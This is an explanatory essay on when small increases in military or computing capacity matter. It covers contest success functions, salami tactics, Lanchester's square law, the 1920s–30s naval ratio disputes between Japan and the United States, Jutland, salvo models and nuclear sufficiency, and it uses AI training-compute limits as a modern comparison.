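# When Small Increases in Military or Computing Power Matter, and How Limits Are Set

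## What marginal increases, thresholds and ceilings are

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for a battleship fleet 70 percent as strong as the American one and got 60 percent. The dispute rested on the claim that a small increase in a rival's capacity decides who is secure once that capacity passes some level. Governments have since made the same claim about nuclear warheads, enriched uranium and, recently, the computing power used for artificial intelligence.

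Strategic capacity is the stock of means (ships, warheads, fissile material, computing power) that a state can use for military or political advantage. A marginal increase is a small addition to that stock, and its importance depends on what it changes rather than on its size. One more battleship in a fleet of twenty is a 5 percent increase, but its importance depends on the rival's fleet and on what the two governments are likely to fight about.

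A threshold is a level at which the effect of further capacity changes, or at which people assume that it changes. It is a fact or belief about the world, whereas triggers and ceilings are levels that lawmakers and treaty negotiators set. A trigger is a legal level above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, while the activity stays allowed. A ceiling is a legal level that the parties may not exceed. If a law requires companies to notify the government of every AI training run above a certain size, that size is a trigger; if the law forbids larger runs, it is a ceiling. Neither law would show that anything dangerous happens at that size. Statutes often use the word "threshold" for both triggers and ceilings, so readers can easily mistake a negotiated number for a measured one.

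### Levels, ratios and rates

A limit can be an absolute level or a ratio between rivals. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Huntington (1958) distinguished motives for arming in the same way. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up between two states or coalitions, each reacting to the other. A government may also arm because it believes in an absolute need, as the United States apparently did when it expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s without reference to any particular rival. But Huntington was suspicious of absolute goals, because he thought a state that announces one is often hiding from its rivals how much superiority it wants.

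If security depends on the ratio between two sides' missiles, a cap of 500 means little until one knows how many the other side has. But the other side's total may hardly matter if security depends on having enough missiles to do a particular job.

Stocks also differ from rates of growth. A country with fewer ships but bigger shipyards may be stronger in five years. The Washington treaty limited both stocks and growth. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists fixed ratios between the battleship fleets, limits on tonnage and armament, and a ten-year halt to new construction, which restrained the rate of growth. By contrast, the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement of 1972 limited stocks by holding the numbers of American and Soviet ballistic missile launchers at their existing levels.

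Two similar abbreviations are used for different measures of computing power. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. A processor running continuously at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, completes 10^22 FLOP. Ten thousand such processors complete 10^26 FLOP in the same time. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce an AI model, and inference compute is the computing power used to run the model afterwards. A ceiling on training compute therefore limits how much computation can go into producing one model, but not how many processors a country owns or how many copies of the finished model it runs.

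### Four shapes of the curve

If a graph shows a state's capacity on the horizontal axis and its security on the vertical axis, the value of one more unit of capacity is the slope of the curve at the state's current capacity. Arguments about small increases are mostly about that slope.

On an *accumulating* curve, each unit adds roughly as much as the one before, or more. Ships that fight together in a line of battle are the usual example. No level stands out as a natural ceiling, so the parties set the number by bargaining.

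A *saturating* curve rises and then flattens. Once a state can destroy everything it would need to, another warhead adds almost nothing. A state therefore gives up little by accepting a ceiling on the flat part of the curve, and would gain little by modestly exceeding it.

On a *step-like* curve, extra capacity does almost nothing until it reaches a certain level, where it makes something new possible. For example, a state with no bomb can't build one with only most of the fissile material it needs. The last kilogram it needs is worth more than all the earlier ones seemed to be, and a ceiling must be far enough below the step to give others time to respond.

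Capacity is *compounding* when an extra unit helps produce more units, as a machine tool helps make other machine tools. The extra unit may change nothing today. Its value over time depends on how fast the stock grows, how long the growth lasts, and whether the rival's stock is growing just as fast.

One stock can follow several of these shapes as it grows. A first nuclear weapon is a step change, the next few dozen may each add to its effect, and the ten-thousandth adds very little. Two experts may agree on the curve but disagree about whether an increase matters because they place the rivals at different points on it.

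### How decisive is a small advantage?

Economists who study contests have a compact way to express the steepness of such a curve when two sides compete. Suppose one side commits forces A and the other B. The first side's chance of winning is

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m).

The formula, a contest success function, goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying and other contests for a prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied it to war, lawsuits and election campaigns. The odds, which are one side's chance of winning divided by the other's, equal (A/B)^m. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly the odds respond to the ratio of forces. At m = 1 the odds equal that ratio, and at m = 0 forces make no difference.

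The table applies the formula to a side with 10 percent more than its rival and to a side that starts equal to its rival and adds 1 percent.

| m | Chance of winning with a 10 percent advantage | Gain from adding 1 percent at parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | about 0.25 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.62 | about 1.25 percentage points |
| 20 | 0.87 | about 5 percentage points |

The same 10 percent advantage gives nearly even odds in one contest and near-certain victory in another. A claim that a 10 percent advantage would be decisive therefore assumes a high m, and needs some evidence for it. Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat are the extreme case. As Hirshleifer points out, the larger force (adjusted for quality) is certain to win in them, which corresponds to m growing without limit and the curve becoming a step at parity.

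The more decisive the contest, the closer the rivals must be to parity for small increases to matter. With m = 20, a side with 25 percent more than its rival wins about 99 times in 100, and a further 1 percent adds only about a fifth of a percentage point. Far from parity, small increases make almost no difference to either side, so a treaty that held the rivals well apart could tolerate a good deal of slippage.

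Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula got the shape of returns slightly wrong. When m is above 1, returns to extra force rise at first and then fall, but the turning point always comes before the two sides are equal. At m = 5, it comes at about 92 percent of the rival's strength. He argued from military experience that the turning point should be at equality, where going from slightly weaker to slightly stronger brings the largest gain. He cited Trevor Dupuy's study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, whose curves generally turn close to equal strength. Dupuy attributed the small gap from equality to the better performance of German units. The study supports a steep stretch near equality, but it covers only land combat in one war.

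Hirshleifer's alternative makes the gap count:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A))),

where k now sets the decisiveness. The two formulas can look much alike near parity and still disagree badly once the scale changes. Take forces of 110 and 100, then of 1,100 and 1,000. With m = 5 the ratio form gives the stronger side 0.62 both times. The difference form with k = 0.02 gives 0.55 for the small forces and 0.88 for the large ones, because the gap has gone from 10 to 100.

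The choice between the two forms matters for limits. If fleets of 100 and 60 both shrink by half, the weaker side's chance of winning stays the same under the ratio form but rises from 0.31 to 0.40 under the difference form (again with k = 0.02). Each time both stocks double, their ratio stays the same but the gap between them widens, so the leader's advantage is unchanged under the ratio form and grows under the difference form.

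The ratio and difference forms differ most when both sides have almost no power. Under the ratio form, a side with none is certain to lose to an opponent with any, so if both have disarmed, the first unit either side acquires raises its chance of winning from one half to certainty. Hirshleifer showed that mutual disarmament can never be stable under this form. Under the difference form, the first unit brings only a finite gain, and peace can hold if the prize is not too large.

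Whether the ratio form or the difference form fits better depends on the contest. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that do not lose effectiveness, and the difference form to suit wars with sanctuaries, poor information and a victor who tires. *New contest success functions* (2014) restates Stergios Skaperdas's result that the ratio form follows if multiplying both forces by the same number should leave the odds unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same number to both should. Adding 100 ships to each side turns ten against twenty into 110 against 120, which looks like a more even fight, so the ratio form seems the more natural choice for fleets that meet on the open sea.

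The ratio form's dominance in the literature is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) found four kinds of theoretical derivation that lead to it, but Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, attributed the preference for ratio forms largely to their simplicity and mathematical convenience. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, consider Hirshleifer's version equally plausible for some applications.

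### The problem of gradual steps

If both sides in the earlier contest with m = 5 start at 100 and one side adds a unit at a time, the first unit raises its chance of winning by a little over one percentage point, and each later unit adds less. No government would fight over any single unit, but fifty of them together raise the chance from 50 to 88 percent.

The strategist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compared salami tactics to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. The name is older, and *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces it at least to the late 1940s and to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted of having his rivals slice away their own party. Schelling argued that the tactic works because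 every promise to resist has a threshold of provocation below which it does not operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. The uncertainty can also hurt the intruder, who may misjudge the threshold, as Schelling thought the Soviet Union did in Cuba.

Fearon's model suggests that a state can give up its territory in small steps even when it foresees the result. Two states divide a territory, and the division determines each one's odds in a war. In every round, one state demands a little more, and the other accepts or fights. Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that a war would do the threatened state as much harm as losing one year's enjoyment of the whole territory, and that this state values next year a tenth less than this one. The demanding state can then take 1 percent of the territory each year. Starting from an even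 split, the other state loses everything in fifty years without a war, because each year's loss is just small enough that fighting isn't worthwhile.

The outcome here also depends on decisiveness. Fearon found that when the odds change sharply with resources near equality, an uneven start tends to end with the weaker state eliminated or nearly so. When the odds change only gradually, the slicing tends to stop at a rough balance.

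### Conspicuous lines

If no single step is worth resisting, a defender needs some other reason to make a stand at one step rather than the next. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that shared expectations provide that reason. His example was the small nuclear weapon. Many planners concluded that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons had no basis, because a small nuclear weapon, judged by its effects, might be just a form of artillery. Schelling replied that they should have been analysing how limits hold rather than explosions. The ground a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border is much like the ground a hundred miles south, yet armies treat the border as a limit because both sides can see it and neither can be confident of finding another if it fails. Whoever crosses such a line reveals something about his intentions, even if he gains nothing by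 crossing it.

This argument is a problem for numerical ceilings. Schelling held that limits of this kind have to be qualitative and discrete. He proposed a test in which several people try to win a prize by writing down the same restriction on nuclear weapons without conferring. He predicted that people who chose something simple, such as no use at all, would find partners, while those who chose a particular size of weapon or number of miles would find few or none. Zero stands out on a continuous scale, but 60 percent is no more obvious a limit than 61. However, Schelling was writing about bargains that the parties never discuss. A signed treaty can make 60 stand out because the number is public and everyone has agreed to it. When someone reopens the talks, 60 is again no more obvious than 61.

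A line that holds by convention can also be mistaken for a point where danger begins. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Bernard Brodie criticized a related habit among those who saw the first use of nuclear weapons as a "firebreak" that must never be crossed. He argued that a government should respond to what the enemy appears to intend, and never automatically because some barrier has been crossed. Schelling could accept much of this, since he held that the line's authority comes from expectations and not from anything physical. Later officials in a ministry or a treaty office may forget that the line is a convention. If it is set at 60 percent, they may treat 61 as a catastrophe, or feel safe at 59 while a rival gains in ways that the number does not measure.

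Fearon's model shows how damaging the first of these mistakes could be. If the odds of winning change smoothly as territory changes hands, some concession is always small enough to be preferable to war. If the odds jump, as they might at a river or a fortified frontier, there may be no such concession, because the side that gains the far bank cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. Fearon adds, crediting the idea to Harrison Wagner, that the jump need not be real. Leaders may simply believe that they have a chance with what they hold now and would have none with any less. They may then go to war over territory whose loss would have hurt them very little.

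## Naval ratios and the argument that small advantages decide battles

The best-known mathematical argument that a small advantage matters in a fleet battle is Lanchester's square law. Under this law, when every ship can aim at any enemy ship, a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of the number of its ships. The law follows from equations of combat that Lanchester, a British engineer, first published in articles in 1914 and then in his 1916 book *Aircraft in Warfare*.

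### How the square law works

Let A and B be the numbers of ships in two fleets. Let a be the rate at which one ship of the first fleet puts enemy ships out of action, and b the same rate for a ship of the second. Each fleet then shrinks in proportion to the number of enemy ships still firing:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Multiply the first equation by aA and the second by bB. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so aA(dA/dt) = bB(dB/dt). Integrating both sides gives

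aA² − bB² = constant.

Each fleet's strength is therefore the quality of its ships multiplied by the square of their number. If the ships are equally good and the fleets fight to the finish, the larger fleet ends with √(A² − B²) ships, where A is its starting number and B is the smaller fleet's. A fleet of ten ships would end with √51, or about 7.1, after fighting seven ships, and with √64, or 8, after fighting six.

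*Weight of Shell Must Tell*, a study of the battle of Jutland by MacKay, Price and Wood (2016), recounts how the French naval officer Ambroise Baudry explained the square law without calculus. When two ships fight one, the lone ship receives twice as much fire as either opponent could deliver alone, and it must divide its own fire between two targets. In proportion to its size, the weaker side therefore loses strength four times as fast as the stronger side.

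The following table shows what each additional ship in the smaller fleet costs a fleet of ten.

| Ships in the smaller fleet | Survivors of the ten | Losses of the ten | Extra loss from the last ship added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.4 |

As in other decisive contests, an extra ship matters most near parity. Going from six ships to seven increases the larger fleet's losses by less than one ship, and the smaller fleet loses all its ships either way. So the square law on its own gives Japan little reason to draw a line between 60 and 70 percent. Seven ships would be safe and six unsafe only if something else happened before or during the battle.

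Better ships can make up for smaller numbers, but they have to be much better. To break even with ten ships, seven must each be about twice as effective as an opposing ship, and six must each be 2.8 times as effective. British planners faced this trade-off in 1906, when a committee under Captain Charles Ottley considered a faster and better-protected battleship. Three of the new ships would cost as much as four ordinary dreadnoughts, so each would have had to be 1.8 times as effective to make up the difference. MacKay and colleagues report that the committee decided to add guns to the fleet first and put off the new ship. Lanchester had not yet published his law, but the decision fits it closely.

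The law assumes that every ship is in range of the enemy, that gunners can see their targets and switch to new ones when those are gone, and that neither side has an effective defence against shells. It also assumes that the rates a and b stay constant and that both fleets keep fighting. Fog or a broken formation can undo the result by keeping part of the larger fleet out of action.

If gunners can only fire into an area where they think the enemy is, a fleet's losses depend partly on how many of its own ships are there to be hit. The equations become dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB, and aA − bB stays constant. Ten ships that fight seven equal ships now end with three, and concentrating them gives no extra advantage. Whether a fleet's strength is proportional to its number of ships or to the square of that number therefore depends on how the weapons work.

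### Beating a larger fleet in pieces

Under the square law, a weaker navy's hope is to concentrate its ships against one part of the enemy fleet at a time. Suppose seven ships meet only five of the enemy's ten, sink them, and then meet the other five. In the first fight the seven have a strength of 49 against 25 and end with √24, or 4.9, ships. In the second they have a strength of 24 against 25 and lose, but only one enemy ship survives. Six ships that try the same thing start with a strength of 36, win the first fight with 3.3 ships left, and lose the second, leaving 3.7 enemy ships afloat.

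In this example, 70 percent is nearly enough and 60 percent clearly isn't, but there is no evidence that Japanese planners derived their ratio this way. The result depends heavily on the enemy splitting evenly in two. If the weaker fleet could divide the ten enemy ships into three equal parts, it would need only 5.8 ships to break even, so six would win. If the enemy split into eight and two, the weaker fleet would need 8.2, and seven would lose badly.

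The German navy planned along these lines before the First World War. In 1899 its staff counted 22 British capital ships (battleships and other large armoured vessels) against 8 German ones. According to MacKay and colleagues, German strategy came to depend on detaching and destroying part of the British fleet, then fighting the rest on equal terms. The Germans adopted this plan even though nobody in Germany appears to have discovered the square law. Officers in the United States, Russia and France had all found its main conclusions independently.

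One of those officers was Bradley Fiske of the United States Navy, whose prize essay of 1905 anticipated Lanchester by about ten years, as Weiss (1962) pointed out in a letter to *Operations Research*. Fiske used tables instead of calculus. Fiske (1916) reprinted them in *The Navy as a Fighting Machine* and, in a footnote, credited a fellow officer, J. V. Chase, with reaching much the same results in 1902. In the tables, the stronger side starts with an offensive power of 1,000, and in each period each side destroys enemy power equal to a tenth of its own. The stronger side finishes with 683 against an enemy that starts with 700, and with 772 against one that starts with 600. The square law gives 714 and 800. Fiske's figures are a little lower because, in his tables, ships put out of action during a period still fire until it ends.

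A second set of tables held the enemy at 1,000 and varied the stronger side. A force of 1,100 lost 678 in winning, while a force of 2,000 lost only 317. Fiske concluded that a navy should be "superadequate", larger than it needs to be to win. He added that nobody can measure skill and morale in advance, so a prudent government should assume that the enemy has more of both. If both navies follow this advice, each has to be larger than the other, so the advice sets no upper limit. The point about skill also weakens the case for a treaty ratio, because a treaty can fix the number of ships but not the ability of their officers. Fiske meant his numbers to include that ability, so 1,000 against 900 could describe two identical fleets with unequal commanders.

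### Why Japan wanted 70 percent

In 1907 Japan adopted a national defence policy that named the United States as the navy's chief hypothetical enemy. At the Naval Staff College in Tokyo, the instructors Sato Tetsutaro and Akiyama Saneyuki worked out what fleet the policy required. They assumed that an attacker crossing the Pacific would need at least one and a half times the defender's strength. If Japan's fleet were 70 percent the size of the American fleet, the Americans would have 10/7, or 1.43, times Japan's strength, and their attack should fail. At 60 percent, they would have 10/6, or 1.67, times Japan's strength, and the attack could succeed.

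The line falls at 66.7 percent, between the two figures, and its position depends entirely on the assumption that an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength. If the attacker needed only 1.4 times, 70 percent would be too little for the defender, and if it needed 1.7 times, 60 percent would be enough. The square law can't determine the right multiple, because under it the larger of two equally good fleets wins however small its advantage. An attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength only if it will lose a good part of its fleet on the way.

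Japanese doctrine met that condition. According to a U.S. Naval Institute profile, Akiyama had by 1904 developed a strategy of wearing down an approaching fleet in successive attacks before the main battle. He drew on foreign writers, medieval Japanese treatises on sea warfare, and what he had seen as an observer with the American fleet off Cuba in 1898. His plan for the war with Russia had seven stages. Destroyers and torpedo boats would attack the Russian fleet south of the Tsushima Strait, the battleships would fight it by day, torpedo craft would attack again at night, and whatever was left would run into mines off Vladivostok.

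Japan's victory at Tsushima in May 1905 made this plan a model for the navy. The Russians had entered the strait unseen, so Admiral Togo lost his chance to weaken them with early torpedo attacks, but he won the main action anyway. The battle was good evidence of Japanese gunnery and seamanship, but it didn't test whether small craft could wear down a fleet before the battleships met, which was the part of the plan the 70 percent ratio most depended on. To face ten American ships on equal terms, Japan had to put three of them out of action beforehand if it had seven ships, and four if it had six.

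### The bargain at Washington

At the Washington conference, the American delegation proposed scrapping many battleships and fixing the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. Two unrelated admirals named Kato divided the Japanese delegation over the proposal. Kato Kanji, the chief naval adviser, insisted that Japan needed at least 70 percent of American strength for national defence. He argued that a country with America's industry needed fewer ships in peacetime because it could build more once war began. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, agreed about American industry but saw it as a reason to accept the American ratio. He argued that if the conference failed, the Americans could build as many ships as they liked, and Japan might end up with far less than 60 percent.

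Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 percent in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The ban covered the Philippines and Guam, where an American fleet would have needed docks and supplies, but not Hawaii. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had wanted scrapped. American code-breakers under Herbert Yardley were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the Japanese government would settle for 60 percent if pressed. This knowledge influenced the final figure at least as much as any estimate of what a defender needs.

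The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. A 70 percent ratio would have given Japan 367,500 tons. The disputed difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the maximum permitted size.

Kato Tomosaburo's supporters could reply that the ban on bases was worth more than those ships. As a rough check, the square law gives six Japanese ships the same odds against 8.6 American ships as seven would have against ten. If breakdowns, lack of repairs and the need to guard supply ships took one or two American battleships in ten out of the line, Japan would regain all it had given up at Washington. Losses of that size were plausible, because the nearest fully equipped American base would now be in Hawaii, more than 3,000 nautical miles from Japan. But such losses were harder to estimate than the number of battleships, which partly explains why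 the ratio remained the centre of the quarrel.

The ratio also looked different to the Americans. With 70 percent, Japan would be hard to attack in its own waters, but it could also seize the Philippines, an American possession, and be fairly sure that the American fleet couldn't relieve them. Kato Kanji called his ratio defensive, which was true for Japan's home islands, but no number of battleships could protect both countries' interests in the western Pacific.

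### Competition moves to other ships

The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers. It capped each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship that scouted for the fleet and protected trade, at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could build. Few existing cruisers were that large, but the maximum soon became the normal design for new ones, much as chip makers later designed products to sit just under export limits. The navies began a new race to build these "treaty cruisers". In 1927 a conference at Geneva tried to extend limits to cruisers and failed, mostly because the British wanted many of them to protect trade routes while the Americans preferred fewer and larger ones.

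Designers also looked for loopholes. The treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier excluded ships under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the small carrier *Ryujo* to weigh less than that. The powers had closed the loophole by the time the ship was finished. In the 1930s Japan built the *Mogami* class as light cruisers with six-inch guns, but designed them to take eight-inch guns later, and made the change at the end of the decade. Because gun calibre was easy to change, limiting it restrained the ships' power only until Japan chose to refit them.

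The London conference of 1930 set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Japanese navy had three demands: 70 percent of the American total in these ships, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The treaty gave Japan the following:

| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
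| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan's overall tonnage fell about 1,300 tons short of 70 percent, less than the weight of one large destroyer. The United States had also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which would keep the actual ratio in that class close to 70 percent until the treaty expired. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, still opposed the treaty because of the 60 percent limit on heavy cruisers and the limit on submarines, which Japan wanted for wearing down an approaching fleet. After a bitter fight over whether a civilian cabinet could overrule the navy on the size of the fleet, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi secured ratification, and Kato resigned. In November 1930 a nationalist gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died the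 following year.

The crisis was too large for the shortfall in total tonnage to explain. Since 1907 the ratio had grown from a planning estimate into a test of national standing and of the navy's independence. Japan had accepted 60 percent once, and Kato's followers believed that accepting it again would mean giving up a principle.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. It now demanded the same upper limit for all the large navies, and walked out of a second London conference in January 1936 when the others refused. Once free of the treaty limits, it began building the *Yamato* class, battleships almost twice the size the treaty had allowed, because it hoped that better ships would make up for having fewer of them.

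But American industry decided the race that followed, as Kato Tomosaburo had feared. Congress authorized an enormous naval expansion in 1940. By late 1941 Japan had about 70 percent of American warship tonnage, close to the figure it had sought for more than thirty years, but its naval staff expected the share to fall to about half in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. This expected decline gave Japan's leaders a reason to fight soon. *Bigger Fleets Win* (Tangredi, 2023), an article by a retired American naval officer, counts eight aircraft carriers on each side at the start of the war. During the war Japan built 18 more carriers of all sizes and the United States built 144.

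The Pacific war therefore never tested the 70 percent doctrine directly. The American fleet advanced in stages, building bases as it went, instead of rushing across the ocean into a prepared ambush as Japanese planners had hoped. By 1944, when the fleets fought their largest battles, the 1941 ratio no longer applied.

### What Jutland can prove

The battle of Jutland, fought between the British and German fleets on 31 May and 1 June 1916, is the closest thing to a test of the square law with the ships it seemed to suit best. The result at first appears to contradict the law, because the larger British fleet lost three modern capital ships and the German fleet lost one.

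MacKay and colleagues think that Jutland supports Lanchester. They track how many heavy guns each side had in action at each moment. The British admiral David Beatty began with ten capital ships against five, a fourfold advantage in square-law strength. He then hurried ahead of his four best battleships and started the fight with six against five. His captains also failed to fire on one German ship. Two German ships were firing on the *Queen Mary* when she blew up, and the *Invincible* also faced two opponents when she was lost. When the main British fleet arrived in a single line, the German commander, Reinhard Scheer, turned away twice and escaped in mist, smoke and darkness.

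The study's explanation is persuasive for the separate stages of the battle, but it also suggests why the law is hard to test. If commanders believe that a smaller fleet will lose everything, the smaller fleet will refuse to fight, and the clean battle that could test this belief won't happen. Admirals who knew the law were therefore helping to prevent the battles it described. John Jellicoe, the British commander, wrote to Lanchester two weeks after Jutland that his law had become "famous in the Grand Fleet".

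Poor ammunition handling and powder that exploded too easily also contributed to the British losses, and neither appears in a simple count of ships. The right unit for counting is also uncertain. The Washington negotiators counted tons, while the preferred unit in Fiske's work and the Jutland study is the gun turret, because a ship can lose one turret and go on firing with the others. But if a hit on a turret can blow up the whole ship, the unit has to be the ship, and the balance at Jutland shifts towards Germany.

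More generally, the study finds that if both fleets split randomly into two parts that fight separately, the average outcome stays the same but becomes much less certain. The typical variation is equivalent to a 36 percent change in the ratio of fighting strengths. Having 10 percent more ships gives a fleet 21 percent more fighting strength, which ordinary disorder can easily outweigh, so a small advantage is reliable only in an orderly battle. The stronger side therefore has good reason to keep its fleet together, as Jellicoe did, and the weaker side has good reason to seek a mêlée.

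### Counting wars and counting battles

Two historical tallies appear to conflict on whether larger numbers usually win. Tangredi examined 28 wars in which naval combat played a substantial part and credited the larger fleet with winning 25. He attributed the other three to smaller fleets with better technology: the Byzantines over various enemies until about the year 1000, the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean in the sixteenth century, and European forces over China in the nineteenth. The figure of 25 is slightly too high, because it seems to include wars between roughly equal fleets, which he says better strategy or crews decided.

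In 1937, *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, printed a tally of a hundred naval battles since 497 BC. The victor had fewer ships in 43 of the 78 battles with usable numbers. (The article gives 44 in places, but its own breakdown adds up to 43.) The article's explanation was that attacking let a commander concentrate his ships against part of the enemy, and the attacker won 80 of the 99 battles with a recorded result.

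The article nevertheless claimed that superior numbers gave an average advantage of about 17 percent. It got this figure by comparing the ratio of attackers to defenders among larger victors with the same ratio among smaller victors. That comparison does not measure whether numbers helped a fleet win. The article also counted seven larger defenders who won, although it listed eight elsewhere. Rearranging the breakdown shows how often each kind of fleet won.

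| Role in the battle | Larger fleet won | Smaller fleet won |
|---|---|---|
| When attacking | 27 of 37 (73%) | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| When defending | 8 of 41 (20%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

In both roles, the smaller fleets did slightly better. Taken at face value, the table suggests that having a larger fleet was no advantage in battle.

Jutland illustrates why that would be a mistake. A smaller fleet can often stay in harbour, and it is more likely to come out when its commander thinks he has an advantage, such as surprise, better crews or a divided enemy. Most hopeless battles are therefore never fought, so they don't appear in a list of battles. The larger fleet may get what it wants because its enemy stays in harbour, but the list doesn't count that as a victory. Tangredi, by contrast, defines victory as achieving the aims of the war, so a navy can lose several battles, replace its ships and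 still appear on his list as the winner.

The data also vary in quality. Ship numbers for ancient battles are often doubtful (the 1937 article gives the Persians 1,207 ships at Salamis, a figure that many historians reject), and they count large and small ships alike. A historian who knows how a battle ended may tend to describe the winner as the attacker. Where the article could compare ships more directly, firepower mattered a great deal. In a group of single-ship duels from the age of sail, where neither side could concentrate two ships against one, casualties rose as the weight of a ship's broadside fell, with one exception.

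Tangredi's list of wars has a different weakness. Rich states tend to have large fleets, but they also have more shipyards and more allies. Their fleets may be larger by the end of a war because they are winning it. Tangredi notes that the United States and Japan began their war with equal numbers of carriers. His list is good evidence that a navy should want to be on the side with more ships and more ability to replace them, but much weaker evidence that having more ships on a given day decides a war.

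Neither tally measures the value of a small increase. Both classify fleets only as larger or smaller, so an advantage of 5 percent counts the same as one of 300 percent. To test the argument between the two Katos, one would need to compare how often defenders survived with 60 percent of the attacker's strength and with 70 percent, preferably when the attacker was far from home.

Total size can mislead in other ways. The Diplomat's *Measuring Naval Power* (2014) criticized treating combined tonnage as battle strength. If the American navy were as strong as the next thirteen or sixteen navies put together, Congress could cut it severely at little risk. But a weak navy fighting close to home may need to defeat only the part of a global fleet that can reach it. American defenders of the Washington ratio had faced the same problem when they gave up new bases in the western Pacific.

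### Missile salvos

Warships now fight mainly with missiles, which they can sometimes shoot down and which can disable a ship with one or two hits. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer and teacher of tactics, replaced Lanchester's continuous exchange of fire with a model of separate salvos. If each ship in fleet A fires s accurate missiles, each ship in fleet B shoots down d of them, and h hits disable a ship, then one salvo costs B

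(sA − dB) / h ships.

The loss can't be less than zero or more than the whole fleet. Swapping A and B gives the other side's loss.

Suppose that every ship fires four missiles, can shoot down three, and is disabled by its second hit. If ten ships fight six and both fleets fire at once, the six fire 24 missiles and the ten can stop 30, so none gets through. The ten fire 40 and the six can stop only 18, so 22 get through, more than enough to disable all six ships. Adding a seventh ship to the smaller fleet doesn't change the outcome, because the ten can still stop all 28 of its missiles. With eight ships, the smaller fleet disables one enemy ship, and with nine it disables three.

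If each ship can shoot down only two missiles, six ships disable two of the ten and seven disable four, so the seventh ship doubles the number disabled. Salvo combat can produce a real threshold, the point where a fleet's fire begins to exceed the enemy's defences. But its position depends on the weapons, and a software upgrade or a better interceptor could move it without changing the number of ships.

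Surprise can matter even more. If five ships locate the ten first and fire before the ten have their defences ready, 20 missiles are enough to disable all ten. Hughes taught officers to "attack effectively first" for this reason, and a larger fleet is less assured of winning in his model than in Lanchester's. His model still favours numbers over rate of fire. Tangredi cites a Navy publication that used the salvo equations to show that a fleet beats one with half as many ships that each fire twice as fast. In the first example above, ten ships would lose five and disable all five of their faster-firing opponents, since both fleets would fire 40 missiles but the larger one could shoot down twice as many.

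Nobody has been able to check the model against a major battle between modern fleets. Tangredi quotes a 2017 warning from the Dupuy Institute, which builds combat models from historical data, that there had been no fighting in the previous 25 years between conventional forces with similar levels of advanced technology and competence. He uses this lack of evidence to criticize officers who say that numbers no longer matter. It is equally a problem for anyone trying to say exactly how many ships would be enough.

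### The 3:1 rule on land

Armies have a rule of thumb similar to the multiple that Akiyama and Sato used, which is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. In the late 1980s American analysts argued over whether the rule showed that NATO could hold back a Soviet invasion of West Germany. John Mearsheimer defended it as a guide to the odds at the point of attack. Joshua Epstein objected that attackers had often won with less than 3:1 and lost with more, and that the rule left out movement, air power and a defender's choice to withdraw.

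Part of the disagreement was about whether to count troops across the whole front or in a single sector. An army with 1.5 times its enemy's total strength can still reach 3:1 or more in one sector by leaving others thinly held, if the defender doesn't notice and respond. So two analysts could accept the 3:1 rule and still disagree about whether the Soviet Union had enough troops. A ceiling on the total number of troops in Europe would not have settled their dispute, because each army could still have chosen where to mass them.

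## When more nuclear weapons stop adding security

In the early 1960s the generals of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, asked for about 10,000 Minuteman intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, kept asking what the limit was, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001). An admiral could always argue for another battleship because battleships had to fight the enemy's battleships, but a few hundred nuclear weapons could wreck the Soviet Union, leaving little for more weapons to destroy.

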